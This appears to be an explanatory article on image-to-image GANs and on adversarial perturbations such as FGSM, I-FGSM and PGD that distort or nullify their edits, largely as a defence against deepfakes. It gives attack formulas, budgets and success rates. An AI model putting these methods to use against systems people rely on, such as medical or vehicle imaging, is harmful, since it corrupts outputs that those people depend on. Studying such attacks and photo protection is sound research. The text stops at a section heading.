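# Image-to-image GANs and their vulnerability to adversarial inputs

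## What is an image-to-image GAN, and how does it change hair colour or add glasses?

An image-to-image GAN, also known as a translation model, is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a changed version of it. It can give a face blond hair, change a winter landscape to summer, or turn a coloured map of where the road, cars and buildings go into a photographic street scene. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, and "adversarial" means that the network learns by competing with a second network.

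Like other neural networks that process images, image-to-image GANs are vulnerable to carefully computed patterns, too faint for a person to notice, that are added to the input. Such a pattern can ruin the output or make the model return the picture unedited. This is dangerous when a doctor or a vehicle relies on the output, but it may also help people who do not want strangers editing their photographs. Both the danger and the benefit depend on what the network computes and what its training rewards.

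### The generator and the discriminator

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means changing those numbers little by little to improve a score, usually by lowering a measure of error called the loss. A GAN trains two networks side by side. The generator, G, produces pictures. The discriminator, D, receives a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, training looks for

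min over G, max over D:  E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here y is a real picture from the training set, z is random noise that the generator turns into a picture, and E means the average over many examples. Updates to D raise the sum by moving scores for real pictures towards 1 and scores for generated ones towards 0. Updates to G lower it through the right-hand term, the only one that depends on G. If D gives a generated picture a score of 0.1, that term is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If D gives it 0.9, the term is log 0.1, or about −2.3. So G lowers the sum by producing pictures that D scores as real. Training alternates between small updates to D and small updates to G.

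The discriminator learns what makes a picture realistic from examples, so nobody has to define it. But the user can't control what a generator produces from noise. A translation model takes a picture as its input, and its designers need a way to tie the output to that picture, because a generator that produced the same realistic but unrelated face for every photograph would satisfy the formula above reasonably well.

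### Pix2pix: learning from pairs

The most direct solution is to show the network the correct output for each input. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) presented a general method for doing this in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, and it became known as pix2pix. Each training example pairs an input x, such as a map that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car or building, with the matching output y, a photograph of the same street.

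With pairs in hand, one might skip the discriminator and simply train the generator to match y pixel by pixel. The trouble is that a label map leaves a lot open. A bus can be red or blue, and an edge can sit a few pixels to either side. A network that minimises pixel error hedges among the possibilities, and the hedge looks like a blur, or like a grey bus. Real photographs do not look like that, so a discriminator catches it. Pix2pix uses both:

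L_cGAN = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))]

total = L_cGAN + λ · E[‖y − G(x)‖₁]

The double bars with the small 1 stand for the L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute pixel differences. λ sets the weight of this term (100 in these experiments). D now receives both the input and the output, so it should give a low score to a sharp photograph of the wrong street.

Isola and colleagues tested how much each part contributes. They ran generated street photographs through a separate network that labels the contents of real ones, and measured how often its labels matched the original map. Training on pixel differences alone gave 42% agreement. Without the pixel term, a discriminator that wasn't given the input gave 22%, and the generator produced nearly the same picture every time. A discriminator that was given the input reached 57%, and adding the pixel term raised this to 66%. Real photographs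 score only 80% on this test, so the best result is 14 points below the score for real photographs.

The generator is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a coarse summary and then expands it again. Shortcuts copy fine detail from the shrinking half straight to the expanding half, so the outline of a car can pass through almost unchanged. The generator also produces nearly the same output each time it receives the same input. The original formula feeds it random noise as well, but it learned to ignore the noise, and the small amount of randomness that Isola and colleagues kept in the layers made little difference. Failures are therefore presumably repeatable too.

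The method also needed little data and computing time. Training on 400 building façades gave decent results in less than two hours on one graphics card, and each translation then took well under a second. However, people could usually distinguish the aerial photographs that pix2pix made from maps from real ones. When shown one of each, they picked the generated image as real in 18.9% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

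### CycleGAN: learning without pairs

For many edits, such as turning a horse into a zebra, there are no before-and-after photographs of the same subject in the same pose. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two unpaired sets of pictures, for instance 939 of horses and 1,177 of zebras.

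An adversarial loss alone cannot do the job here. The discriminator checks whether the output looks like a zebra, and there are endless ways to assign zebras to horses that pass this check. CycleGAN therefore trains a second generator, F, for the return journey, and demands that a round trip end where it began. Zhu and colleagues gave the example of a sentence that goes from English into French and back, and ought to come out as the original sentence. They named the requirement cycle consistency:

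L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The full loss adds this penalty, with a weight of 10, to an adversarial loss for each direction. If G turned every horse into the same zebra, F could not recover the original horse, so the penalty would be large.

The loss requires only that the original be recoverable, so a generator can satisfy it without translating the image faithfully, by hiding a faint trace of the input in the output. Still, the approach works surprisingly well for a method trained without correct answers. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on turning maps into aerial photographs, people mistook CycleGAN's pictures for real ones in 26.8% of trials, compared with at most 2.1% for the other unpaired methods they tried. Paired examples still help when they are available. In the labelling test on street scenes, CycleGAN reached 52% agreement, while pix2pix, which trains on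 pairs, reached 71%.

### StarGAN: one face from black hair to blond

A CycleGAN generator makes one fixed change, so converting between every pair of k kinds of picture, in both directions, takes k(k − 1) generators, or twelve for four hair colours. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a single generator, G(x, c), which takes the picture x and a label c describing the desired result. This suits attribute edits, which change one property of a face and are meant to keep the person recognisable. The training data came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. StarGAN used the labels for hair colour, gender and age.

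A photograph of a young woman with black hair has the label c′ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), where the five numbers stand for black hair, blond hair, brown hair, male and young. To make her hair blond, the program uses the target label c = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The photograph is 128 pixels on each side, with three colour values per pixel. The program copies each of the five numbers in c across its own 128-by-128 grid and stacks these grids on the colour values, so the generator receives eight numbers at every position. Its first layers condense this input into a 32-by-32 grid with 256 numbers at each point. Six blocks of layers then process the grid, and the last layers expand it into a full-size colour picture. Anything the network has learned about where hair is and what blond looks like came from training with three losses, not from a hand-programmed hair detector.

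The adversarial loss is the familiar one:

L_adv = E[log D_src(x)] + E[log(1 − D_src(G(x, c)))]

The discriminator has two outputs in StarGAN. D_src estimates whether a picture is real, and D_cls estimates which labels fit it. The attribute-classification loss comes in a version for real photographs, which trains the discriminator, and a version for generated ones, which trains the generator:

L_cls(real) = E[−log D_cls(c′ | x)]

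L_cls(fake) = E[−log D_cls(c | G(x, c))]

Suppose the generator's first attempt leaves the woman's hair dark brown, and D_cls gives the target label, blond, a probability of 0.1. The penalty is −log 0.1, about 2.3. Once the hair is convincingly blond and the probability reaches 0.9, the penalty drops to about 0.1.

Last comes the reconstruction loss, which is cycle consistency with one generator used twice. G takes the blond picture together with the woman's original label, c′, and should return the photograph she started with:

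L_rec = E[‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁]

Training lowers L_D = −L_adv + L_cls(real) for the discriminator and L_G = L_adv + L_cls(fake) + 10 · L_rec for the generator. If the generator returns the photograph unchanged, the picture is realistic and the reconstruction is perfect, but the classification loss stays high. If it returns a different blond woman, the classification loss is low, but the reconstruction loss is high because the first woman's features are gone. A yellow smear over the top of the head might keep both of these losses low, but the adversarial loss should then be high. To keep all three losses low, the generator has to return roughly the same face with different hair.

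(In practice Choi and colleagues swapped the logarithms in L_adv for a more stable variant, the Wasserstein loss, in which the discriminator gives an open-ended score. The division of labour is the same.)

After training, the discriminator is no longer used. G makes each edit in a single pass, and it works on people who were not in the training set. Choi and colleagues asked 146 crowd workers to choose the best of four systems' edits, judging realism, the quality of the change and whether the person still looked the same. StarGAN won 66.2% of the votes for hair colour and 70.6% for ageing. Its lead was smaller for gender, where it won 39.1% against the runner-up's 31.4%. The votes only compare systems from 2016 and 2017 with each other, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone would have mistaken the results for photographs.

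### AttGAN, and why glasses are harder

The same method can add glasses. In *Attack as the Best Defense*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues trained one CycleGAN to turn black hair blond and another to add glasses. In *AttGAN*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) trained a single model to make both edits, along with eleven others such as baldness, a moustache and an open mouth.

AttGAN splits the generator into an encoder, which compresses the face x into a set of numbers z, and a decoder, which builds a face from z and a list b of thirteen attributes:

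z = G_enc(x),  output = G_dec(z, b)

To add glasses, the user changes the eyeglasses entry in the list from 0 to 1 and leaves the other twelve unchanged. The decoder must then draw frames over the eyes of the face encoded in z. The losses resemble StarGAN's, except that AttGAN doesn't translate the edited face back to the original. Instead, during training the decoder also reconstructs the face from z and its original attributes, and the loss compares this reconstruction directly with the input.

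He and colleagues removed the losses one at a time. Without the reconstruction loss, the attributes were correct but the faces turned into other people. Without the classification loss, the model just reproduced its input. Without the adversarial loss, the output was again a copy of the input, with some noise, even though the classification loss still penalised outputs that lacked the requested glasses or blond hair. He and colleagues suspected that the generator had learned to add faint noise that made the classifier detect the attribute without a visible change, but they left the question open. If they were right, the model had produced adversarial perturbations by accident, and the discriminator is part of what normally prevents this.

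Adding an object is harder than recolouring. Recolouring hair keeps its geometry, so the network can carry the edges over from the input and shift the colours. Glasses have edges that the input does not contain, so the generator must create them, line them up with the eyes and the tilt of the head, and cover part of the face plausibly. The "Eyeglasses" label in CelebA also covers both sunglasses and thin wire rims, and He et al. had to extend their model with extra inputs to get any control over the style. Removing dark glasses is difficult because the input gives no information about the eyes behind them.

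The experiments mostly fit this account. Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN often succeeded in changing colour and texture but had little success with shape. It barely altered the picture when used to turn dogs into cats, and they suspected this was because the generator's design favours changes of appearance. In comparisons by He and colleagues, an earlier face editor called Fader Networks produced blurry results, especially when adding glasses. Their own model, AttGAN, failed most often on large changes, such as making a person with plenty of hair bald.

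Adding glasses tends to be harder for these models than changing hair colour, but this depends on the model's design. When He and colleagues retrained their own network in the style of Fader Networks to handle many attributes at once, glasses were among the few edits that worked at all, and hair colour was not. None of these papers was designed to compare the two edits under equal conditions.

### Where people use them, and the competition from diffusion models

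Face editing is the best-known use, from filters that change hair or age to deepfakes, which are manipulated pictures of real people. Yeh and colleagues cite DeepNude, which produced fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed people, as an example of the harm. Street scenes have been a standard task since pix2pix, usually with Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs of city traffic. In medicine, translation models convert one kind of scan into another. StarGAN, first used on faces, was applied to magnetic resonance imaging within a few years, according to the review *Generative Adversarial Network for Image Synthesis* (2020). Other applications include colouring black-and-white photographs, turning aerial pictures into maps and rendering thermal images in natural colour.

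Diffusion models are now also used for image-to-image tasks, often with better results than GANs. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, and an input picture can guide this process. *Harnessing Diffusion-Yielded Score Priors for Image Restoration* (2025) reports that in photo restoration, GANs are fast but usually fall short on quality, while diffusion models produce excellent images but need many computationally intensive steps.

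*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) gives an unusually clean comparison of speed, because its GAN and the rival diffusion model have a similar structure and take about the same time per step. The GAN needs one step and the diffusion model about 250. The large version of the diffusion model took 15.3 seconds per picture on a Titan RTX graphics card, or about 0.06 seconds per step. However, both models generate pictures from scratch rather than translating existing ones. For image-to-image translation, *OT-ALD* (2025) timed three existing diffusion methods on tasks such as turning cats into dogs and male faces into female ones, and found averages between 17 and 92 seconds per picture on a newer card, the RTX 4090.

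Those figures overstate GANs' speed advantage, because the *OT-ALD* tests didn't use faster sampling methods for diffusion. Such methods cut the number of steps to a few tens, and some hybrids need only one. CycleGAN-Turbo, for example, is a one-step diffusion model trained further with CycleGAN's losses. *CycleVAR* (2025) reported that it ran about 44 times faster than Cycle-Diffusion, a multi-step method. Adversarial training is therefore still used partly as a component of other systems, and the distinction between GANs and diffusion models has become less clear.

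Speed matters most when the edit has to happen live. *From massive models to mobile magic* (Vakunov and Svystun, 2025) describes how YouTube runs effects such as cartoon faces on a phone while the user is filming. The engineers train a small model to imitate a large generative one. According to TechRound, a technology news site, the large model was at first StyleGAN2, a GAN, and later Google's Imagen, a diffusion model. Both needed too much computation to run live. This is good evidence that fast models are useful, but weaker evidence for GANs in particular, because a diffusion model had replaced the GAN as the model being imitated.

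Medical imaging shows a similar trend. *Do We Really Need Diffusion?* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that, when paired scans are available, diffusion doesn't improve quality enough to justify the extra computation. Its own fast alternative is a plain U-Net that works in one pass and has no discriminator. GANs therefore face competition from diffusion models, which can produce better images, and from ordinary networks, which are simpler.

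Image-to-image GANs are still in use. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark for tools that protect photographs against deepfakes, describe current attribute editors as based mainly on GANs or diffusion models, and they still include StarGAN among the models they test the tools against. StarGAN is small, public and nine years old. Much of the research on adversarial inputs to translation models uses it or CycleGAN, and the results do not necessarily hold for newer models.

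### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a network fail. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, write it as an addition to the picture:

x̃ = x + η,  with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

The original photograph is x, the perturbation is η, and x̃ is the picture that the model receives. The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. The woman's photograph from the StarGAN example contains 49,152 colour values (128 × 128 × 3), and an attacker may shift every one of them up or down by as much as ε. Random noise of that strength would do little, so the attacker chooses the direction of each shift based on the network under attack.

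How much change a budget allows depends on the scale of the colour values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a program rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 levels. If they run from −1 to 1, as they do at the output of StarGAN's generator, the same budget allows about 6 levels. Yeh and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 25 levels, and describe the changes as imperceptible. Whether people would notice them probably depends on the picture, since changes are easier to see on smooth skin than in curly hair.

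An attack can make a translation model fail in two ways. A distorting attack leaves the output visibly broken, while a nullifying attack makes the model return its input almost unchanged, so that the black hair stays black. In much of this research, the "attacker" is the woman in the photograph, or someone acting for her, trying to stop a stranger from using their own model to edit her picture without permission. A picture that she treats in this way before posting it is called a protected photograph.

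How much the attacker can achieve depends on what she knows about the stranger's system. In the white-box setting, she knows the network's structure, all its parameters and any defences around it. This is realistic when she knows that the stranger uses a public model, such as the official StarGAN release. In the grey-box setting, as Ruiz and colleagues define it (others use the term differently), she knows the model and its parameters but not what the stranger does to her photograph before feeding it to the model. For instance, the stranger might blur it slightly, which could erase a delicate pattern.

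In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see inside the model. Yeh and colleagues consider this the natural case for deepfake tools, because the makers of these tools tend to conceal them. They assume that the attacker can at least submit pictures and see the results. Baek and colleagues use the term for a weaker position, in which the attacker has no direct knowledge of the model and must, for example, compute the perturbation on a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Someone who posts a holiday photograph today without knowing who will download it or what software they will use is in this weaker position.

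## How does an invisible change to the input ruin the output?

To protect her photograph from a stranger who uses StarGAN, the woman in the earlier example has to find the most damaging direction for each of 49,152 small shifts in colour values. Ruiz and colleagues found these directions with the gradient, which is also used to train neural networks. During training, a program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss and adjusts the parameters accordingly. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and does the same with the picture's colour values.

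### What the attack maximises

Ruiz and colleagues write the problem as

max over η:  L(G(x + η), r),  with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

As before, x is the photograph, η the perturbation and G the generator. L measures the distance between two pictures, and r is a reference picture that the attacker chooses. The natural choice is r = G(x), the edit that the stranger would get from the untreated photograph. The perturbation then pushes the output as far from that edit as the budget allows, so this is a distorting attack.

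Replacing "max" with "min" makes the perturbation pull the output towards the reference r, which could be a plain black picture or the photograph itself. Choosing the photograph (r = x) gives a nullifying attack, because the distance is smallest when the model returns the photograph unchanged.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose that a picture has only two pixels, a and b, and that the model turns them into a single output pixel:

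G = 3a − 2b

The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.05. If she raises both a and b by 0.05, the change in a raises the output by 0.15 and the change in b lowers it by 0.10, so the output rises by only 0.05. If she instead raises a and lowers b by the same amount, both changes raise the output, and it rises by 0.25, five times as much. Lowering a and raising b by 0.05 lowers the output by 0.25.

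The best attack here changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so the attacker only has to choose whether to raise or lower each one. For that, the attacker only needs to know that one weight is positive and the other negative, not that their values are 3 and −2.

A real generator has no fixed list of weights like this, but the gradient plays a similar role. For each colour value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker gets the whole gradient by running the network once forwards, to compute the output, and once backwards, to trace the loss back to the input. Random guessing would find one of the two best combinations half the time with two pixels, but practically never with 49,152 colour values, and most of the random shifts would cancel each other out.

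### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

Ruiz and colleagues adapted three methods that other researchers had developed against classifiers, the networks that assign labels to pictures. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇L(G(x), r))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The sign function replaces every positive number in it with +1 and every negative number with −1, so each colour value moves up or down by the full budget. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes FGSM as the linearised version of the maximisation problem. FGSM would therefore give the exact answer if the loss kept the same slope all the way to the edge of the budget.

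In a real network, the slope changes as the input changes. Suppose that in the two-pixel model, the output rises with a only until a has increased by 0.02, then falls at the same rate. FGSM measures the slope only at the start and raises a by the full 0.05. The last 0.03 of that increase lowers the output, which ends up only 0.07 higher. If the attacker had raised a by only 0.02, the output would have ended up 0.16 higher.

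The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes many small steps and measures the slope again before each one:

x̃ₜ = clip(x̃ₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(G(x̃ₜ₋₁), r))),  starting from x̃₀ = x

In each round, the program computes the gradient at the current picture, moves every colour value by the step size α, and then clips the result by pulling back any value that is more than ε from the original. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, defines the clip as min(max(x′, x − ε), x + ε), where x′ is the picture after the step. Ruiz and colleagues mostly used 20 steps with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. At these settings, a value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after five steps, which leaves fifteen for correcting values whose best direction has changed.

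Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the same steps but starts from a random point within the budget. The starting point can matter, as it does in the two-pixel model with the bend. A search that begins by pushing the output up reaches about 0.16 and stays there. Lowering a and raising b would have pushed the output down by 0.25, because the bend lies only in the upward direction. A random start gives the search some chance of finding the direction that changes the output more.

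All three formulas move the output away from r. To move it towards r, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### Why the search needs a small push

With r = G(x), FGSM fails and returns the photograph unchanged. The output for the untreated photograph is the same picture as the reference, so the distance between them is zero. A distance can't go below zero, so the search starts at a minimum, where the gradient and its sign are both zero.

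In the two-pixel model (without the bend), the loss is the squared distance d², where d is the amount by which the output has moved. Its slope is 6d with respect to a and −4d with respect to b, so both slopes are 0 at the start. Raising a by 0.001 moves the output by 0.003 and changes the slopes to 0.018 and −0.012. The sign function discards their size, so the next step has full strength and goes in the right direction. If the first change had lowered the output, both signs would have flipped and the search would have moved toward −0.25 instead.

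PGD includes this push. Ruiz and colleagues give formulas for FGSM and I-FGSM that lack it, yet they report large distortions for both methods with r = G(x), so something must have moved the search off its starting point. The most likely explanation is a small random start, but tiny rounding differences between two runs of the network might also be enough, since the sign function turns any non-zero number into a full step.

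### How well it worked

Ruiz and colleagues tested the methods in the white-box setting on four translation models: StarGAN, CycleGAN, pix2pixHD and GANimation. Pix2pixHD is a high-resolution successor to pix2pix. GANimation, from 2018, changes facial expressions, which the user controls through 80 "action units", codes for facial movements such as raising an eyebrow. For StarGAN, they took 50 random faces from CelebA and attacked all five edits of each, for a total of 250 attacks. For GANimation, they attacked 80 expressions on each of 50 faces. They tested pix2pixHD on 50 label maps from Cityscapes, and CycleGAN on turning zebras into horses and photographs into imitation Monets.

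The budget was ε = 0.05. Ruiz and colleagues don't state the scale of the colour values, but it can't be 0 to 1, because the average change per colour value in StarGAN's output was as high as 1.134. A scale from −1 to 1 fits, and on that scale the budget allows a change of about 6 of the 255 grey levels.

An attack counted as a success if its output differed from the edit of the untreated photograph by an L2 score of at least 0.05. Judging by the reported numbers, this score is the mean squared difference between the two pictures. If so, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 grey levels per colour value.

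| Model and task | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD | Mean L2 score, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, face attributes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
| pix2pixHD, label maps to street scenes | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN, zebras to horses | 21% | 100% | 100% | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN, photographs to Monets | 22% | 100% | 100% | 0.802 |
| GANimation, expressions | 0% | 34.9% | 30.4% | 0.046 |
| GANimation with ε = 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 83.7% | 0.098 |

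On StarGAN, I-FGSM changed the output by an average of about 145 grey levels per colour value and left little of the face, although it changed no input value by more than 6. Even FGSM, which takes a single step, passed the threshold every time there. On CycleGAN, repeated steps raised the success rate from about a fifth to 100%. PGD, which adds a random start, did only slightly better than I-FGSM on CycleGAN and slightly worse on the other models.

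GANimation held up better. About a third of the attacks succeeded at the standard budget, and it took twice that budget, or about 13 grey levels, to reach 93.9%. This may be partly because the model generates new colours and an attention mask that marks where to use them, and copies the rest of the picture from the input. If only a tenth of the picture changes, the squared error in that tenth has to average 0.5 to bring the average for the whole picture up to 0.05. An obviously smeared mouth could therefore still count as a failed attack.

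The threshold can also count an attack as successful when it has done little damage. Ruiz and colleagues chose 0.05 after looking at a series of damaged StarGAN outputs and noting that the distortion was very noticeable above that value, but they did not ask other people to judge the pictures. *ID-Guard* (2024) shows an output that scores above 0.05, measured over the face, even though the attack has only darkened the face and the person is still recognisable. It therefore counts an attack as successful only if a score for the output's resemblance to the person also falls below 0.4. This criticism probably matters little for StarGAN, whose average score was thirty times the threshold, but it matters more for models that score just above it.

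Other groups have repeated the StarGAN result. *Anti-Forgery* (2022) found that PGD succeeded on 100% of StarGAN's edits but on 80.5% of AttGAN's. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) reports that an older white-box attack, used as a baseline, had success rates of 100% on StarGAN, 89.2% on AttGAN and 70.0% on HiSD, another face editor. StarGAN seems to be an unusually easy target, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how other models will do. The 2026 paper also reports that its own method blocks changes of hair or skin colour in HiSD more easily than the addition of glasses, because glasses are a new object.

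These founding results came from tests on models from 2017 and 2018, under conditions that favoured the attacker. She even knew which edit would be requested, and nobody blurred her photograph before the model edited it or trained the model to resist such attacks. Later sections cover weaker attackers, these defences and current deepfake tools.

### Choosing what to aim at

The reference r makes a large difference when the attacker takes more than one step. Ruiz and colleagues compared five choices of r on StarGAN and measured how far each one moved the output from the normal edit, G(x). With I-FGSM, which takes several steps, pushing the output away from G(x) gave a score of 1.574, and pushing it away from the input photograph, x, gave 1.444. Pulling it towards a white picture gave 0.694, towards random noise 0.532 and towards a black picture 0.335. With single-step FGSM, all five scores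 were between 0.319 and 0.409.

The attack using G(x) scored highest, as expected, because the score measures exactly what that attack maximises. All five choices also scored far above the success threshold, and a stranger who wanted a blond portrait would have little use for a picture pushed towards solid black. Pushing away from x saves one run of the generator, because the attacker doesn't have to compute the normal edit first. It also avoids the flat start, because the edited picture already differs from the photograph.

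An attacker can also target the network's internal representation of the image, an idea that comes from earlier work on other generative models. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes attacks on variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the picture from the list, and on the VAE-GAN, a version trained with a discriminator. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other only the compressed lists. An attacker puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. One person sends it to the other, whose software rebuilds it as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

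Kos and colleagues tried three ways of finding such a change. In the first, they trained a classifier on the compressed lists and tried to fool it. In the second, they made the rebuilt picture match a chosen target picture. In the third, they made the compressed list match the target's list, without rebuilding any picture during the search. On photographs of house numbers, where they tried to turn other digits into a zero, matching the lists produced about 85 convincing zeros in 100 attempts, matching the pictures produced about 5, and trying to fool the classifier did not work at all. On faces from CelebA, however, matching the pictures gave the better results.

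Kos and colleagues also tried pushing the compressed list as far as possible from the original one, but this usually failed. They attributed the failure to the fact that this distance can grow without limit. Their method penalized changes to the picture, and a penalty can't restrain the search if the reward is unlimited. Ruiz and colleagues instead set a hard budget for changes, which keeps the picture close to the original however large the reward becomes.

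The two groups also had different goals. An attacker who wants to turn a three into a zero has to control the output, but one who wants to spoil a deepfake only has to damage it. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tabacof and colleagues, who attacked autoencoders at about the same time, found them much harder to fool than classifiers. Kos and colleagues mention that when Tabacof's group attacked the output directly, the rebuilt pictures only became blurrier. That didn't achieve the group's goal, but blurring a deepfake might help the woman in the photograph.

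Ruiz and colleagues adapted the attack on compressed lists to StarGAN, which has no such list, by targeting the numbers inside each of the network's layers separately. With ten steps of PGD, the scores ranged from 0.218 to 0.817 depending on the layer, compared with 1.365 for an attack targeting the finished picture. Every version passed the threshold, but at least for StarGAN, targeting the inner layers had no advantage over targeting the finished picture.

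### The discriminator, and making the model do nothing

Another group published the same basic attack at about the same time. In *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Yeh, Chen and colleagues trained four CycleGANs on celebrity portraits, one each to turn smiles into frowns, make black hair blond, make people bald and add glasses. They also trained pix2pix and pix2pixHD to make black hair blond. They introduced the terms "nullifying attack" and "distorting attack", and searched for both kinds of perturbation with 100 steps of PGD. *OGAN* (2020), which attacks face-swapping software, credits the distorting attack to both groups.

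One of the simpler ideas Yeh and colleagues tried first was adding random noise to the photograph, but this did not stop the edit. Kos and colleagues had found the same with their autoencoders, where random noise as strong as the successful perturbations made no significant difference. The direction of the pixel shifts therefore matters, as it did in the two-pixel example.

Yeh and colleagues then looked for a perturbation that would make the discriminator reject the generator's output, since attacks on classifiers often reuse the training loss. This worked poorly. They suggest that, because the generator and discriminator improve together, the discriminator's gradient at the end of training reflects only the subtle differences that still separate generated pictures from real ones, so it doesn't show how to ruin a face. They also trained a second discriminator to favour unedited pictures.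 Using it in the attack kept the smile in place but spotted the picture with an iridescent, oily colour, because this discriminator had learned about smiles and not about picture quality.

Measuring the distance between pictures directly worked much better. The distorting attack broke the output of all four CycleGANs. The nullifying attack made them return a picture close to the original, usually with a smooth background where the perturbation had largely vanished. Squared differences worked best as the distance measure. With absolute differences, the hair-colour model returned a face with a green spot on the lower lip.

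The better attack depends on what the woman wants. Yeh and colleagues suggest the nullifying attack for someone who wants the correct picture to circulate, and the distorting attack for someone who wants any tampering to be obvious. They also tested whether a stranger could defeat the nullifying attack by running the model repeatedly on its own output. After four passes the smile still hadn't turned into a frown, though small flaws had built up and visibly degraded the picture.

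The nullifying attack scored 0.36 for blond hair and 0.08 for glasses. The score depends partly on how much the normal edit changes the picture, so this gap does not necessarily mean that glasses are harder to block. For the smile model, which changes the picture little, the score was 0.02 even though the attack clearly worked in the examples. The distorting attack scored about the same for blond hair (0.16) and glasses (0.14).

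The main weakness of these experiments is the large perturbation budget. Yeh and colleagues used 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 grey levels, which is about eight times the budget of Ruiz and colleagues. A perturbation that large would probably be visible in many photographs. As they raised the budget, the damage from the distorting attack grew quickly and then levelled off. The nullifying attack was less predictable, and its best budget differed from model to model. For the smile model, a small perturbation was enough, and a larger one overshot.

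### Not knowing which edit the stranger will choose

So far the attacker has known which edit to expect. In practice, the woman may guess that a stranger will use StarGAN without knowing whether he will make her blond or old. StarGAN's generator receives the label c along with the picture, so *MagDR* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) writes the function under attack as G(x + η, c). Changing c changes the function and its gradient.

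The two-pixel model also illustrates this. Suppose 3a − 2b is the output for "blond" and 2a + 3b is the output for "old". The best perturbation against "blond", raising a and lowering b by 0.05, shifts that output by 0.25 but shifts the output for "old" by only 0.05. The best perturbation against "old", raising both by 0.05, shifts that output by 0.25 but shifts the output for "blond" by only 0.05. Raising a by 0.05 and b by 0.01 is a compromise that shifts both outputs by 0.13, about half as much as the best attack on either edit.

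Ruiz and colleagues proposed two ways of finding such compromises. The joint method adds up the losses for all the possible edits and follows the gradient of the sum:

x̃ₜ = clip(x̃ₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ Σ L(G(x̃ₜ₋₁, c), r))),  with the sum over all edits c

The iterative method takes a step against one edit at a time, going through the list in order and returning to the first edit after the last. Each step runs the generator only once, so it takes much less compute than a step of the joint method, which needs 80 runs for a model with 80 edits.

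They tested the joint and iterative methods on GANimation, where they had noticed that perturbations often failed to carry over from one expression to another. They kept the budget at 0.05 but increased the search from 20 steps to 80. A perturbation computed for the wrong expression succeeded in 45.7% of cases, and one computed for the right expression succeeded in 68.7%. The joint method succeeded in 53.8% and the iterative method in 75.6%.

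Surprisingly, the iterative method beat an attack that was given the right expression. Both had the same budget, so the second attack could have found the same perturbation or a better one, and its search must have stopped short of the best solution. Switching between expressions may have helped the iterative method escape local optima, as a random start can, but Ruiz and colleagues did not test this. The figure of 68.7% is not the upper limit for a perturbation of this size. PGD reached 30.4% on the same model with 20 steps, so the length of the search seems to matter a great deal.

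Guessing the wrong expression hardly matters when the goal is to nullify the edit. In a second experiment, Ruiz and colleagues looked for perturbations that made GANimation return its input unchanged. Without an attack, the model changed the picture by an average of about 12 grey levels per colour value. With a perturbation designed for the wrong expression, the average change was about 0.2 grey levels, and the joint and iterative methods reduced it further. The woman's protected photograph would therefore come back almost unchanged even if she had guessed wrong, provided that the stranger used this model and didn't alter the picture first.

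Yeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they computed a single perturbation against all four of their CycleGANs at once, by adding up the losses. The nullifying attack still worked on every model, but the distorting attack did less damage than it had against one model at a time. They suggest this is because a nullifying attack has the same target for every model, the original photograph. The distortions have no common target, so the shifts that would break one model's output can partly cancel those that would break another's. They show example pictures but report no success rate. They also chose the four models themselves, so the woman would still need to know which models to include.

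## Why are these networks so sensitive to small changes?

The attacks by Ruiz and colleagues changed StarGAN's output about eight times as much as GANimation's with the same budget. An explanation should therefore cover both why translation models amplify small changes and why some amplify them much more than others. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together. One applies to any network with many inputs, while others come from how translation models learn or how the generator is designed.

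### Many tiny changes add up

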